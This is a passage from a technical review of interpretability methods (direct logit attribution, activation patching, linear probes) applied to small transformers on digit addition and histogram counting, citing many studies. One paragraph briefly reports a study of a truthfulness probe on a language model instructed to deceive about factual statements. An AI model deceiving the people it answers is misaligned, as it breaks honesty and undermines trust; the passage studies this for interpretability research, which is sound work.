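When a logit is split among thousands of components, the number that seem to matter can depend on whether their shares are measured against the net contribution or the sum of absolute contributions. Oskin split the logit of the predicted token among the individual FFN units and attention channels of a 12-layer model. The top 53 components were typically enough to reach 90% of the net contribution, but reaching 90% of the sum of absolute contributions took 23,971, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel.

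### When later components remove a contribution

DLA rests on the implicit assumption that whatever a component adds stays in the residual stream until the end. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components might erase earlier outputs to make room for new ones. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives a concrete example of such erasure making DLA misleading.

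They studied a language model with four layers and followed the output of one head in the first layer. To measure how much of that output b remained in a later vector a, they used the projection ratio:

```
PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²
```

The ratio is 1 when the first head's output is fully present and 0 when none of it is left. It stayed close to 1 until attention in the third layer, where it dropped to nearly 0. Six of the eight heads in that layer added vectors pointing in the opposite direction to this output, and together they typically removed about 91% of it.

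Janiak and colleagues tested whether this was a reaction to the first head by subtracting its output from the values that those six heads receive. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 normally. Most of the erasure therefore depends on the first head's output.

When later components erase what a head wrote, DLA gives two large contributions that mostly cancel. Across 30 text samples, the head's contribution to the difference between the top two predictions correlated at −0.70 with the contribution from its erasure. On average, the erasure cancelled about 61% of the head's contribution.

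Janiak and colleagues also constructed four prompts on which the head seemed to contribute to the right word. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its apparent contribution hardly changed, so the head had not used the prompt to work out the answer. The same test strongly affected other heads with large attributed contributions.

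This evidence comes from one head in a small model, but large contributions can be misleading in larger models too. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined why language models write the wrong plus or minus sign in mathematics. In a Phi model, one head contributed 2.89 to the wrong sign's lead on determinant problems, more than any FFN. Removing that head lowered the lead by only 0.46, and this effect disappeared in a repeat of the experiment.

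DLA can also understate a component's importance. In a Gemma model from the same study, some late heads made no direct contribution, but removing them still changed the lead because later FFNs used their output.

A one-layer model avoids part of this problem. Nothing runs after the FFN, so removing it subtracts exactly its attributed contribution from the logits. The same may not hold for attention, because the FFN runs after it and could cancel some of its output. The 60% that attention supplies in the MoE might therefore include contributions that the FFN partly removes. The projection ratio between the FFN's output and attention's output would help check this, since consistently negative values would suggest erasure.

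### The error from the final normalisation

Most language models normalise the final vector before the unembedding, which breaks the exact sum. In RMS normalisation, the model divides the final vector r by a measure of its size, ρ(r), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. DLA usually keeps ρ fixed at its value in the intact run, an approximation that *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes for a related form of normalisation. The contributions then still add up, but they no longer equal the direct effect of removing a component's output c from the final vector:

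```
DLA(c)           = u_t · (γ ⊙ c) / ρ(r)
direct effect(c) = u_t · (γ ⊙ r) / ρ(r)  −  u_t · (γ ⊙ (r − c)) / ρ(r − c)
```

For example, suppose the score for the correct token is 10 before dividing by ρ, and ρ is 2, so the logit is 5. A component that supplies 4 of the 10 gets a DLA contribution of 4/2 = 2. If removing it also shrinks ρ to 1.5, the new logit is 6/1.5 = 4. The direct effect is then 5 − 4 = 1, half the DLA contribution.

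Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for all the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1000 text sequences. The average gap between DLA and the direct effect was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% interval 30% to 66%). They then fine-tuned a copy of the model while replacing each normalisation step with a fixed linear scaling, and the error fell to zero. In a control model fine-tuned with normalisation in place, the error was 58%, so normalisation was its sole cause, as the formulas imply.

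The 49% figure applies to the raw logit of the correct token and may overstate the error for comparisons between two answers. Changing ρ rescales all the logits together. If they share a large common offset, the rescaling shifts them all by a similar amount, and the shift mostly cancels when one logit is subtracted from another. Oskin ran into this problem on GPT-2, where removing components changed the raw logits in the opposite direction to the one predicted. He therefore recommends measuring the correct token's logit minus the highest other logit. Repeating the comparison by Baroni and colleagues with logit differences would show how much of the 49% remains when comparing answers.

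Normalisation also complicates comparisons between an intact model and an ablated one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) explains that if an ablation shrinks ρ, every remaining component's path to the logits becomes stronger by the same factor. A component's contribution can then grow even if its output has not changed. Smithline and Mascioli's main models avoid both problems because they have no normalisation.

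### Corrected forms of attribution

Some corrections only make the contributions add up to the model's margin. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* includes the gain and the size of the final vector in its calculation, and the sum then has a mean error of 0.045 nats in a Qwen model and 0.048 nats in SmolLM3.

OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 need a different correction because they normalise each component's output before adding it to the residual stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that leaving out this step gave a reconstructed total of 3.05 where it should be 1, while including it gave 0.9999. Even with such corrections, DLA does not measure what later components do with an output.

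Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tried to correct for later components too. To find the heads that language models use to retrieve an answer from a long text, they scored each head by how much more it contributed to the answer from the relevant passage than from the rest of the text. In Qwen3-8B, mean-ablating the top 50 heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answers from 0.401 to 0. Overlap fell to 0.292 when they ablated the top 50 heads from the strongest earlier method, and to 0.148 when, as a control, they ranked heads by the same comparison between passages but used only attention weights.

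Direct contributions can therefore identify a group of heads that matters, but they rank heads within the group less reliably. Only two of the ten heads with the highest direct contributions in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also among the ten that activation patching ranked highest.

Gema and colleagues made the correction with a tuned lens, a linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output from that layer's residual stream. It can account for normalisation and later attention, but not for the nonlinear effects of later FFNs. In Gemma-3-27B, it added two heads from layer 11 to the top of the ranking. The correction did not reliably improve the ranking. Removing many of its top heads did more damage than removing the same number from the uncorrected ranking, but removing only the first few did less.

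Chen and colleagues instead pass the credit for a logit backwards through the network, so a component that supplied information to a later head or FFN receives part of that later component's credit. In GPT-2 small, their method recovered known connections between heads, but it also gave high credit to components in the first layer on every prompt, even those without the task.

To separate these cases, they compared each prompt with a similar one that lacked the task. Without the task, the components that mattered for it contributed much less to the answer, while first-layer components contributed about as much as before, as a constant bias would. The same comparison would be easy to make on add-7. If a component contributes the same amount to the difference between two candidate tens digits with and without a carry, it does not help the model decide whether to carry.

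## Activation patching: which component decides the answer

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component adds to an answer's logit, but a large contribution does not always help the model choose between two answers. Activation patching tests whether a component affects that choice. An experimenter runs the model on two inputs that need different answers, then reruns it on one of them with a single component's output copied from the other run. If the prediction changes, it depends on information in that component's output. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used the method in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, and Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a variant called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

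### One pair of numbers, step by step

Smithline and Mascioli used patching on add-7 in the tens, hundreds and overflow places. (The ones place always requires adding 7, so no two numbers need different operations there.) For each place, they followed the same steps:

1. Pair up numbers that need different operations at that place, such as copying a digit and adding 1 to it.
2. Run the model on both numbers and save the outputs of attention and the FFN at the position that produces the digit.
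3. Rerun one number with attention's output from the other number inserted, and record whether the predicted digit changes.
4. Do the same with the FFN's output.

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted digit changes. Smithline and Mascioli typically had 200 to 400 pairs for each place and averaged the rates over five seeds.

If a prime marks the values saved from the other number, the two patched runs compute:

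```
attention patched:  logits = W_U ( x_embed + x'_attn + FFN(x_embed + x'_attn) )
FFN patched:        logits = W_U ( x_embed + x_attn  + x'_ffn )
```

The FFN runs after attention, so it also processes the inserted attention output. Patching attention can therefore change the answer directly or through the FFN, while patching the FFN changes only the last term.

Take the numbers 521 and 524. Since 521 + 7 = 528, the model has to copy the tens digit, 2. Since 524 + 7 = 531, it has to add 1 and write 3. The position that produces the tens digit holds the answer's ones digit, which is 8 for the first number and 1 for the second. Suppose the components make these contributions to three of the logits (the values are invented):

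| Contribution | Logit of 2 | Logit of 3 | Logit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, 521 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Attention, 521 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| FFN, 521 | 6 | 5 | −6 |
| Attention, 524 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| FFN, 524 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

For 521, the logits add up to 10, 5 and 0, so the model correctly writes 2. The FFN supplies 6 of the 10. It also cancels the embedding's tendency to repeat the 8. The experimenter now changes one component at a time in the run on 521:

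| Change to the run on 521 | Logit of 2 | Logit of 3 | Logit of 8 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Attention's output from 524 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| FFN's output from 524 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| FFN's output set to zero | 4 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The second row assumes that the FFN's output stays the same when attention's output changes. If the FFN switched to its output for 524, the prediction would still be 3.

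Attention determines the digit in this example, even though the FFN contributes most of the correct digit's logit. The FFN raises the logits for 2 and 3 by similar amounts for both numbers, so swapping its output makes little difference.

### Flip rates on add-7

In the tens place, patching attention changed the prediction in about half of the pairs. Patching the FFN changed it in only about a tenth, even though the FFN supplies about 60% of the correct logit. Smithline and Mascioli explain that attribution measures the size of a contribution, while patching measures whether swapping it changes which digit ranks first.

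The two flip rates add up to about 60%, so in at least 40% of the pairs neither patch changed the prediction. In those pairs, the model still predicted the original digit when only the embedding and one component came from the original run. Patching both components at once would show how often the embedding alone is enough.

Patching attention changed predictions more often than patching the FFN in most combinations of digit place and model design. The main exception was the hundreds place, where patching the FFN changed more predictions in the dense model, the GLU and the MoE-GLU.

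The hundreds place may depend more on the FFN because the model has to combine two facts to detect a carry there. In the tens place, the answer's ones digit, which the position already holds, is enough to determine whether there is a carry. In the hundreds place, the position holds the answer's tens digit. That digit can be 0 because a 9 became 0 and produced a carry, as in 594 + 7 = 601, or because it was 0 all along, as in 501 + 7 = 508. The model therefore also has to check whether the input's tens digit was 9, and a nonlinear layer is well suited to checking two conditions together.

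This does not explain why the MoE was different. With the FFN removed, the MoE-GLU keeps nearly as much accuracy as the MoE, but its flip rates in the hundreds place follow the dense model's pattern. Flip rates and accuracy without the FFN therefore rank the designs differently.

A high flip rate for the FFN also does not show that the FFN computed the difference between the two numbers, because its saved output already reflects whatever attention passed to it. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related problem in language models that receive contradictory examples. Some heads detect the contradiction and later heads resolve it. Patching the detecting heads with outputs from a consistent prompt removes the contradiction, so these heads wrongly appear to resolve it.

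Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for separating such cases, changes what one component passes to a single recipient. In a one-layer model, there are only two paths from attention to the logits:

```
direct path:      W_U ( x_embed + x'_attn + FFN(x_embed + x_attn) )
through the FFN:  W_U ( x_embed + x_attn  + FFN(x_embed + x'_attn) )
```

This would be a useful test for redistribution. Most flips should occur through the direct path if attention has taken over the computation, and through the FFN if attention only collects the digits for the FFN to combine.

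### Why patching and zeroing can disagree

The tens-place flip rates seem to be for the dense model, since the 60% share matches that model's overall figure. Zeroing its FFN leaves only about 10% of the tens digits correct, which makes the FFN look almost indispensable. But swapping the FFN's output through patching changes only about 10% of the predictions, so by that measure it looks almost irrelevant.

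Both results can be correct. Zeroing also removes any part of the FFN's output that is the same for every number, while patching keeps it because the inserted output comes from a real input. In the worked example, the model writes 8 when the FFN is zeroed because nothing cancels the embedding, but it still writes 2 when the FFN's output is patched in from 524.

Zeroing a component tests whether the model can work without it, while patching tests whether it carries the information that distinguishes two inputs. A component that does the same necessary job for every input will have a large effect when zeroed and a small one when patched.

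Patching can create an unrealistic combination of values, even when each value is realistic on its own. With attention patched from 524 into 521, the FFN receives the embedding of an 8, which implies no carry, together with attention's output for a number that has a carry. No number produces this combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, or it can produce behaviour that reveals little about how the network normally works.

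A simple control is to patch between numbers that need the same operation and have the same tens digit, such as 521 and 522. Any flips in these pairs come from general disruption, and their rate gives a baseline for the other pairs.

On modular addition, the answer position always holds the equals sign, so inserting attention's output from another question exactly reproduces that question's run. If the model gives different answers to the two questions, patching attention must change the prediction, whatever the design of the FFN.

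### Necessary and sufficient outputs

With language models, researchers usually pair a clean prompt, on which the model shows some behaviour, with a corrupted prompt that lacks the relevant information. They can then patch in two directions. *Noising* inserts a component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run, which tests whether the original output was necessary for the behaviour. *Denoising* inserts a component's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, which tests whether that output is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

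A component's output can be necessary for the right answer without being sufficient, or the reverse. Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the redundant case, the model gives the right answer if at least one outputs 1. In the joint case, it needs a 1 from both.

| Patch | Redundant case (A or B) | Joint case (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A alone | B is still 1, so the answer survives | The answer is lost |
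| Denoising A alone | The answer returns | B is still 0, so nothing changes |

Noising alone would miss both components in the redundant case, and denoising alone would miss both in the joint case. These misses can affect measurements of redistribution, because components that can substitute for each other resemble the redundant case, and components that complement each other resemble the joint case.

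Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to classify connections between components in GPT-2 small. They labelled a connection joint if they found it only by noising, redundant if only by denoising, and additive if by both. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing a second joint connection did little further damage, and removing a single redundant one had almost no effect. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one.

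The result for single redundant connections follows partly from the method, since these are the connections that noising did not detect. The comparison between one and two removals is better evidence. The labels also depend on finding about the same number of connections in each direction, because otherwise some additive connections are mislabeled.

On add-7, neither number is corrupted, so one patched run can test both necessity and sufficiency. Suppose we replace attention's output for 521 with its output from 524. If the model no longer writes 2, the original output was necessary for that answer. If it writes 3, the inserted output was also sufficient for 524's answer. The flip rate counts every change, including a change to a digit that is neither number's answer, so it measures only necessity. Counting how often the new prediction matches the other number's answer would measure sufficiency.

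### When the effect depends on the rest of the model

Real components rarely fit the redundant or joint case perfectly. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, generalised the difference between the two patching directions into a quantity that can be measured for any component. Let Y(x) be the model's score on the clean input x, and Y(x, M(x')) its score on x with component M's output from the corrupted input x'. Then:

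```
denoising effect = Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x')
noising effect   = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x'))
interaction      = noising effect − denoising effect
```

The rest of the model processes the corrupted input in the denoising run and the clean input in the noising run. The interaction is therefore how much the component's effect depends on which input the rest of the model processes. Most studies use noising and treat the result as the component's own contribution, but it includes this interaction.

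Vaidvanathan and colleagues demonstrated this in GPT-2 small with 1000 pairs of prompts. In the clean prompts, as in Li and Janson's comparison, the model had to continue a sentence with whichever of two names had appeared only once. The corrupted prompts had the same form but used three different names, so no name was repeated. The score was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

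| Attention head | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the answer | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Head 5 in layer 5, which helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |

The head that copies the answer has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but it ranks only twelfth under noising because the rest of the model can largely make up for its loss when given the clean prompt. The other head ranks second under noising. It has almost no effect under denoising because it works through later heads, which also need other information from the clean prompt.

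Ranking heads by denoising instead of noising would still miss some heads, though different ones. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and using it as a diagnostic, but its sign does not fully identify a component's role. Heads that help detect the repeated name and heads that push towards the wrong name both have positive interactions.

The effects of replacing components one at a time also may not add up to the effect of replacing them together. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with a later year, replacing the second layer's FFN output with its average lowered the score by 0.374, and replacing the third layer's lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects.

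The interaction disappears if everything after the component is linear. In the add-7 models, only the unembedding, which is linear, follows the FFN. The FFN's interaction is therefore zero when the score is a difference between two fixed logits, and both patching directions give the same effect. That effect equals the difference between the FFN's direct contributions on the two inputs, so it can be calculated from direct logit attribution without any patching.

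Attention can have an interaction because the FFN follows it. With e and a for the embedding and attention's output, and u for the difference between the two answers' rows of W_U, the formula becomes:

```
interaction = u · [ FFN(e + a) − FFN(e + a') − FFN(e' + a) + FFN(e' + a') ]
```

The interaction is zero if both inputs have the same token at the position, since then e = e'. But in the tens place of add-7, numbers with and without a carry always have different tokens at that position. No choice of pairs can guarantee that the interaction disappears, so it is worth measuring attention's effect in both directions.

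### Choosing the pairs

Patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. As *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) puts it, the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task. The same is true of pairs of numbers in the tens place of add-7:

| Pair | Correct tens digits | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| 521 and 524 | 2 and 3 | Only the carry |
| 521 and 541 | 2 and 4 | Only the input's tens digit |
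| 521 and 564 | 2 and 7 | Both |

For 521 and 541, the position holds an 8 in both runs, so patching attention reproduces the other run completely and must change the prediction. This confirms that attention brings in the tens digit but does not show which component handles the carry.

Pairs that differ in both respects mix the two questions. Patching attention's output from 564 into the run on 521 might make the model answer 6, which is 564's tens digit with no carry added. That counts as a flip even though the carry information had no effect.

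Smithline and Mascioli describe their pairs as matched but do not state which digits the two numbers share. There are 210,000 pairs of a number with a carry into the tens place and a number without one (700 × 300), and 2100 of these have the same tens and hundreds digits. They used only 200 to 400 pairs, so their matching rule must be stricter. If most of the pairs had different tens digits, patching attention should have changed nearly all predictions. About half changed, which suggests that many pairs had the same tens digit. Separate results for pairs with the same and different tens digits would show whether this is right.

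Every pair in the overflow place must include one of the seven numbers from 993 to 999, so using more pairs there only reuses those seven.

Interactions also tend to be larger when the inputs differ more. For GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of attention heads under noising and denoising. The rankings correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and at 0.919 when two names were exchanged. The correlation fell to 0.509 when all the names were replaced, and to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Similar prompts make noising and denoising agree more closely, but they can hide components. For example, a head that helps detect repeated names shows an effect only if the corrupted prompt removes the repetition.

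Even with suitable pairs, patching may not identify a unique set of components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used patching to find the connections that five Pythia language models need to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. The connections looked different for common and rare tokens, but those found for one frequency group also worked for the others. Repeated searches on the same group also found different connections. As a check, the researchers trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

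Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that patching supports claims about average effects on the tested prompts, but not the claim that a particular set of components is the only mechanism. A difference in patching results between a dense model and an MoE model is therefore better evidence of a strategy shift if it exceeds the differences between seeds of the same design.

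### Choosing the score

Like accuracy, the flip rate reflects only changes in the top answer. In the worked example, the answer 2 leads 3 by 5 logits for 521 and trails it by 5 for 524, so the margin differs by 10 between the two runs. Patching attention moves the margin from 5 to −3, or 80% of that difference, and patching the FFN moves it from 5 to 3, or 20%. The flip rate is 100% for attention and 0% for the FFN.

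The flip rate can also depend on which number the experimenter reruns, because margins differ between numbers. If swapping the FFN's output always lowers the margin by 2, it changes the prediction for a number with a margin of 1 but not for one with a margin of 5. Low flip rates for the FFN may therefore partly reflect large margins.

A common alternative expresses the change in the logit difference as a share of the difference between the two unpatched runs:

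```
recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)
```

A recovery of 0 means that patching had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. But general damage to the model can also raise recovery. Suppose the corrupted run gives the right answer a logit of 5 and the wrong answer a logit of 10, and the clean run gives the reverse. A patch that only lowers the wrong answer's logit to 5 has a recovery of 0.5, even though it doesn't raise the right answer's logit.

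Scoring each answer separately exposes this problem. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies a model that chooses between short-term and long-term options, and reports both the logit difference and each answer's log-probability for 160 pairs of prompts, with changes from short to long and from long to short. For add-7, these scores could show whether exchanging the FFN's output leaves the margin almost unchanged or regularly shrinks it without changing the digit.

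## Linear probes: where the information becomes readable

A linear probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity, such as a count or a carry, from a model's internal vectors. Comparing probe accuracy at different points in the model shows where that quantity becomes readable. This is useful for histogram counting, where all four designs get only 10% to 12% right without their FFNs but may count in different ways.

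### Training and testing a probe

Training a probe takes four steps, and the model's own weights stay fixed throughout:

1. Run the trained model on many inputs, and save the vector r at one chosen point along with the correct value of the quantity.
2. Set some of the inputs aside for testing.
3. On the remaining inputs, fit a matrix W and constants b so that softmax(W r + b) gives the correct value a high probability.
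4. Measure how often the most probable value is correct on the test inputs.

On add-7, Smithline and Mascioli trained probes to read which operation a digit requires (add 7, add 1 or copy) from the output of attention or the FFN. They trained on 70% of the 1000 numbers and tested on the rest. They reason that because a linear probe is so weak, a score of 100% must mean the vectors for the three operations are linearly separable.

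Even a perfect probe score would not show that the component computed the operation. In the tens place, the position already holds the answer's ones digit, which determines whether there is a carry, so a probe could read the operation from the embedding alone. If one probe covers all four places, it can also score 90.6% by identifying the place and choosing its most frequent operation. A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline from an earlier point in the model.

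### Attention lift and FFN lift

In a one-layer transformer, there are three natural points to read the residual stream: after the embedding, after attention and after the FFN. The gain in probe accuracy from one point to the next is the lift of the component between them:

```
r_0 = x_embed
r_1 = x_embed + x_attn
r_2 = x_embed + x_attn + x_ffn

attention lift = accuracy(r_1) − accuracy(r_0)
FFN lift       = accuracy(r_2) − accuracy(r_1)
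```

Smithline and Mascioli measured both lifts for histogram counting. Inventory-based counting needs hidden units that respond selectively to particular symbols. They also fed each symbol's embedding directly into the FFN and recorded the share of hidden units that passed a strict threshold for this selectivity.

| Design | Probe accuracy after attention | Attention lift (points) | FFN lift (points) | Token-selective units | No-FFN accuracy |
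|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 75.5 ± 8.1% | 57.2 | 24.4 | 33% | 11.5% |
| GLU | 28.2 ± 1.7% | 10.1 | 71.7 | 93% | 9.8% |
| MoE | 90.3 ± 3.7% | 72.2 | 9.2 | 50% | 12.0% |
| MoE-GLU | 36.6 ± 5.3% | 17.8 | 62.9 | 96% | 10.5% |

The dense model and the GLU differ by 47 points in how accurately a probe can read the count after attention, but by less than 2 points in no-FFN accuracy. Ablation therefore missed a large difference in how the two designs count.

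Replacing the dense FFN with a mixture of experts raised probe accuracy after attention by 15 points and no-FFN accuracy by half a point. The 95% interval for the rise in probe accuracy is about 4 to 26 points (Welch's method, five seeds per design). Adding experts to the GLU also raised probe accuracy, by 8 points (interval 1 to 16). Experts seem to make the count more readable after attention in both families, but gating reduces readability by much more.

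The two lifts are really one measurement. Probe accuracy starts and ends at nearly the same values for every design, so a larger attention lift means a smaller FFN lift. Subtracting the attention lift from the accuracy after attention gives the starting accuracy, which is 18% to 19%. A probe can score this by always choosing the most common count, since the embedding contains only the current token and its position. Adding the FFN lift to the accuracy after attention gives the final accuracy, which is at least 99.5%.

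### Why ablation and probing disagree

In a one-layer model, both tests use exactly the same vector, r_1, but they read it differently:

```
no-FFN accuracy:  how often the correct count has the highest score in  W_U r_1
probe accuracy:   how often the correct count has the highest score in  W r_1 + b
```

Training fitted the unembedding W_U to vectors that already included the FFN's output, whereas the experimenter fits the probe's W and b directly to r_1.

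In the earlier example, the FFN translated attention's count y into scores, and accuracy without the FFN was 25% no matter how precisely attention counted. A probe could learn the same slopes and constants as that FFN, so it would score 100% when attention counted exactly.

The FFN computes its output from r_1 alone. If a probe can read the count almost perfectly after the GLU, r_1 must already have contained the count, even though a linear probe after attention could read it only 28% of the time. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the general rule that a low probe score shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point. The FFN lift therefore measures how much the FFN changes the form of the information rather than how much information it adds.

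Inventory-based counting shows how the count can be present but unreadable. Take the sequence 7, 3, 7, 7, 12, 3, 30, 5, 5, 7, and suppose that attention averages the ten embeddings equally. At two of the positions, r_1 then contains these amounts of each symbol's embedding:

| Current token | 7 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (count 4) | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
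| 3 (count 2) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

A linear probe that treats all symbols alike can read only the total, which is the same for every count. Treating them differently does not help on average, because every symbol is equally likely to have any count. The FFN avoids this problem by using a separate hidden unit for each symbol.

### Is the counting really relation-based?

Smithline and Mascioli call the dense model and the MoE "relation-style", by which they mean that attention compares the tokens and the FFN only translates the resulting number.

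The probe accuracies of 76% and 90% support the claim that attention in these models compares tokens. If the attention weights did not depend on the tokens, the probe's score for each count would be a sum of separate terms, one for the current token and one for each token in the sequence. No term could reflect whether two tokens match, so the probe would do no better than always giving the most common count, which is far less accurate.

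The result is still puzzling, because Behrens and colleagues argue that softmax attention needs a special start token for relation-based counting. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) supports this with models that count cells of the same colour in a grid. A model without a softmax learned to give each matching cell a weight of about 0.23, so dividing the total by 0.23 recovered the count. A standard model with a softmax did not learn this.

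Having four heads does not solve this problem, because each head's weights still sum to one. The learned position vectors in Smithline and Mascioli's models might solve it.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows how a position vector can carry the count. In its task, the model has to count how many times the last token of a sequence appears. The last token attends almost entirely to its k copies, including itself, so each copy gets a weight of about 1/k. If only the last position carries a certain tag, the tag appears in attention's output with strength 1/k, and the FFN then has to turn 1/k into k.

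In histogram counting, every position needs its own count, but one fixed position could serve as a reference for the others. Suppose that in a sequence of ten tokens, matching tokens get weight 3 and others get weight 1, and the first position's weight is multiplied by 5. If the first token does not match the current one, its share of the attention falls from 5/16 (31%) when the count is 1 to 5/22 (23%) when the count is 4, so a probe could read the count from this share.

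The signal would be imperfect, because the share jumps to 50% for a count of 4 if the first token matches. That might explain scores that are high but not perfect, though other explanations are possible. Retraining the models without position vectors would test this explanation. If the high scores after attention disappeared, position vectors would be the likely cause.

The evidence for the claim about the FFN is weaker. Relation-based counting needs no token-selective units, but a third of the dense model's 512 units (about 170) are token-selective. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, that is enough for an inventory if the units cover every symbol.

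The share of token-selective units is even higher in the MoE, at 50%. The MoE is therefore more relation-based than the dense model when measured by attention lift, but more inventory-based when measured by the share of selective units. A probe cannot resolve this disagreement, because it shows that the count is readable after attention but not that the FFN reads it there.

### Readable information that the model does not use

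The main objection to probes is that a model may contain information that plays no part in its answer. For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a language model chose the wrong value from its prompt, a probe on the final layer could still read the correct one 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

A probe can also rely on different signals from those the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to deceive and had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. They split the model's vectors into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector using a few active features. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly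 small changes in them affected the model's answer.

Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's reading.

In histogram counting, the intact models are almost always right, so their FFNs must use some information about the count, but it is unclear whether they use the same signal as the probe. The dense model's FFN might compute its answer symbol by symbol without using the readable count.

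### Controls for what a probe can learn by itself

A probe might also score well because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

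They tested probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model:

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it could memorise almost any labels. The comparison between layers matters more for measuring lifts. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy but clearly lower selectivity than the second, so accuracy alone can be misleading about where information is most readable.

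The same control would not work well if applied directly to histogram counting. It would assign a random count to each of the 32 symbols, and a linear probe can easily memorise 32 labels from vectors of 128 numbers because the current token's embedding stays in the residual stream. Control accuracy would be close to 100%, and even the MoE's selectivity would be negative.

That would not discredit the probe, because a symbol's real count changes from one sequence to the next, so the probe cannot memorise it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a similar objection to the original control task, because the task gives "love" a single label although the word can be a noun or a verb. The probe on the embedding is a better control for histogram counting. It has access to the same symbols and positions but scores only 18% to 19%.

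For add-7, the main thing to control for is the position in the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem with probes that predict whether patching in a vector from a chain of reasoning will succeed, since vectors from earlier positions succeed more often. As a control, the study shuffled the labels among vectors at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main results did better with the real labels. On add-7, shuffling the operations within each digit place would remove the advantage a probe gets from recognising the place.

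Randomising a network's weights tests whether training was needed to make the information readable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) found that a probe on BERT, a language model, could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance even when all of BERT's weights were random. For histogram counting, an experimenter could keep the trained embeddings, reset attention to random weights and train a new probe. The difference between the new probe's score and the original would show how much of the gain in probe score from attention depends on what attention learned.

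### Removing the information and checking the answer

None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers remove what the probe reads while the model runs and check whether its answers get worse. A common version removes only the probe's direction, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually leaves the information in place.

Suppose a model stores a value y twice, as the vector (y, y), and a linear probe reads the first number. Removing the direction the probe reads leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can still read y from the second number. If the model uses the second number, its answers stay the same, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that those answers do not depend on y.

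Jiang found that removing a probe's direction from a trained model can leave the information readable to a new probe. In one model that tracked whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, a new probe scored 0.988 after the removal, compared with 0.987 before. Jiang therefore kept fitting new probes and removing their directions until no probe did better than chance or he reached a set limit on the number of directions. As a control, he removed the same number of random directions.

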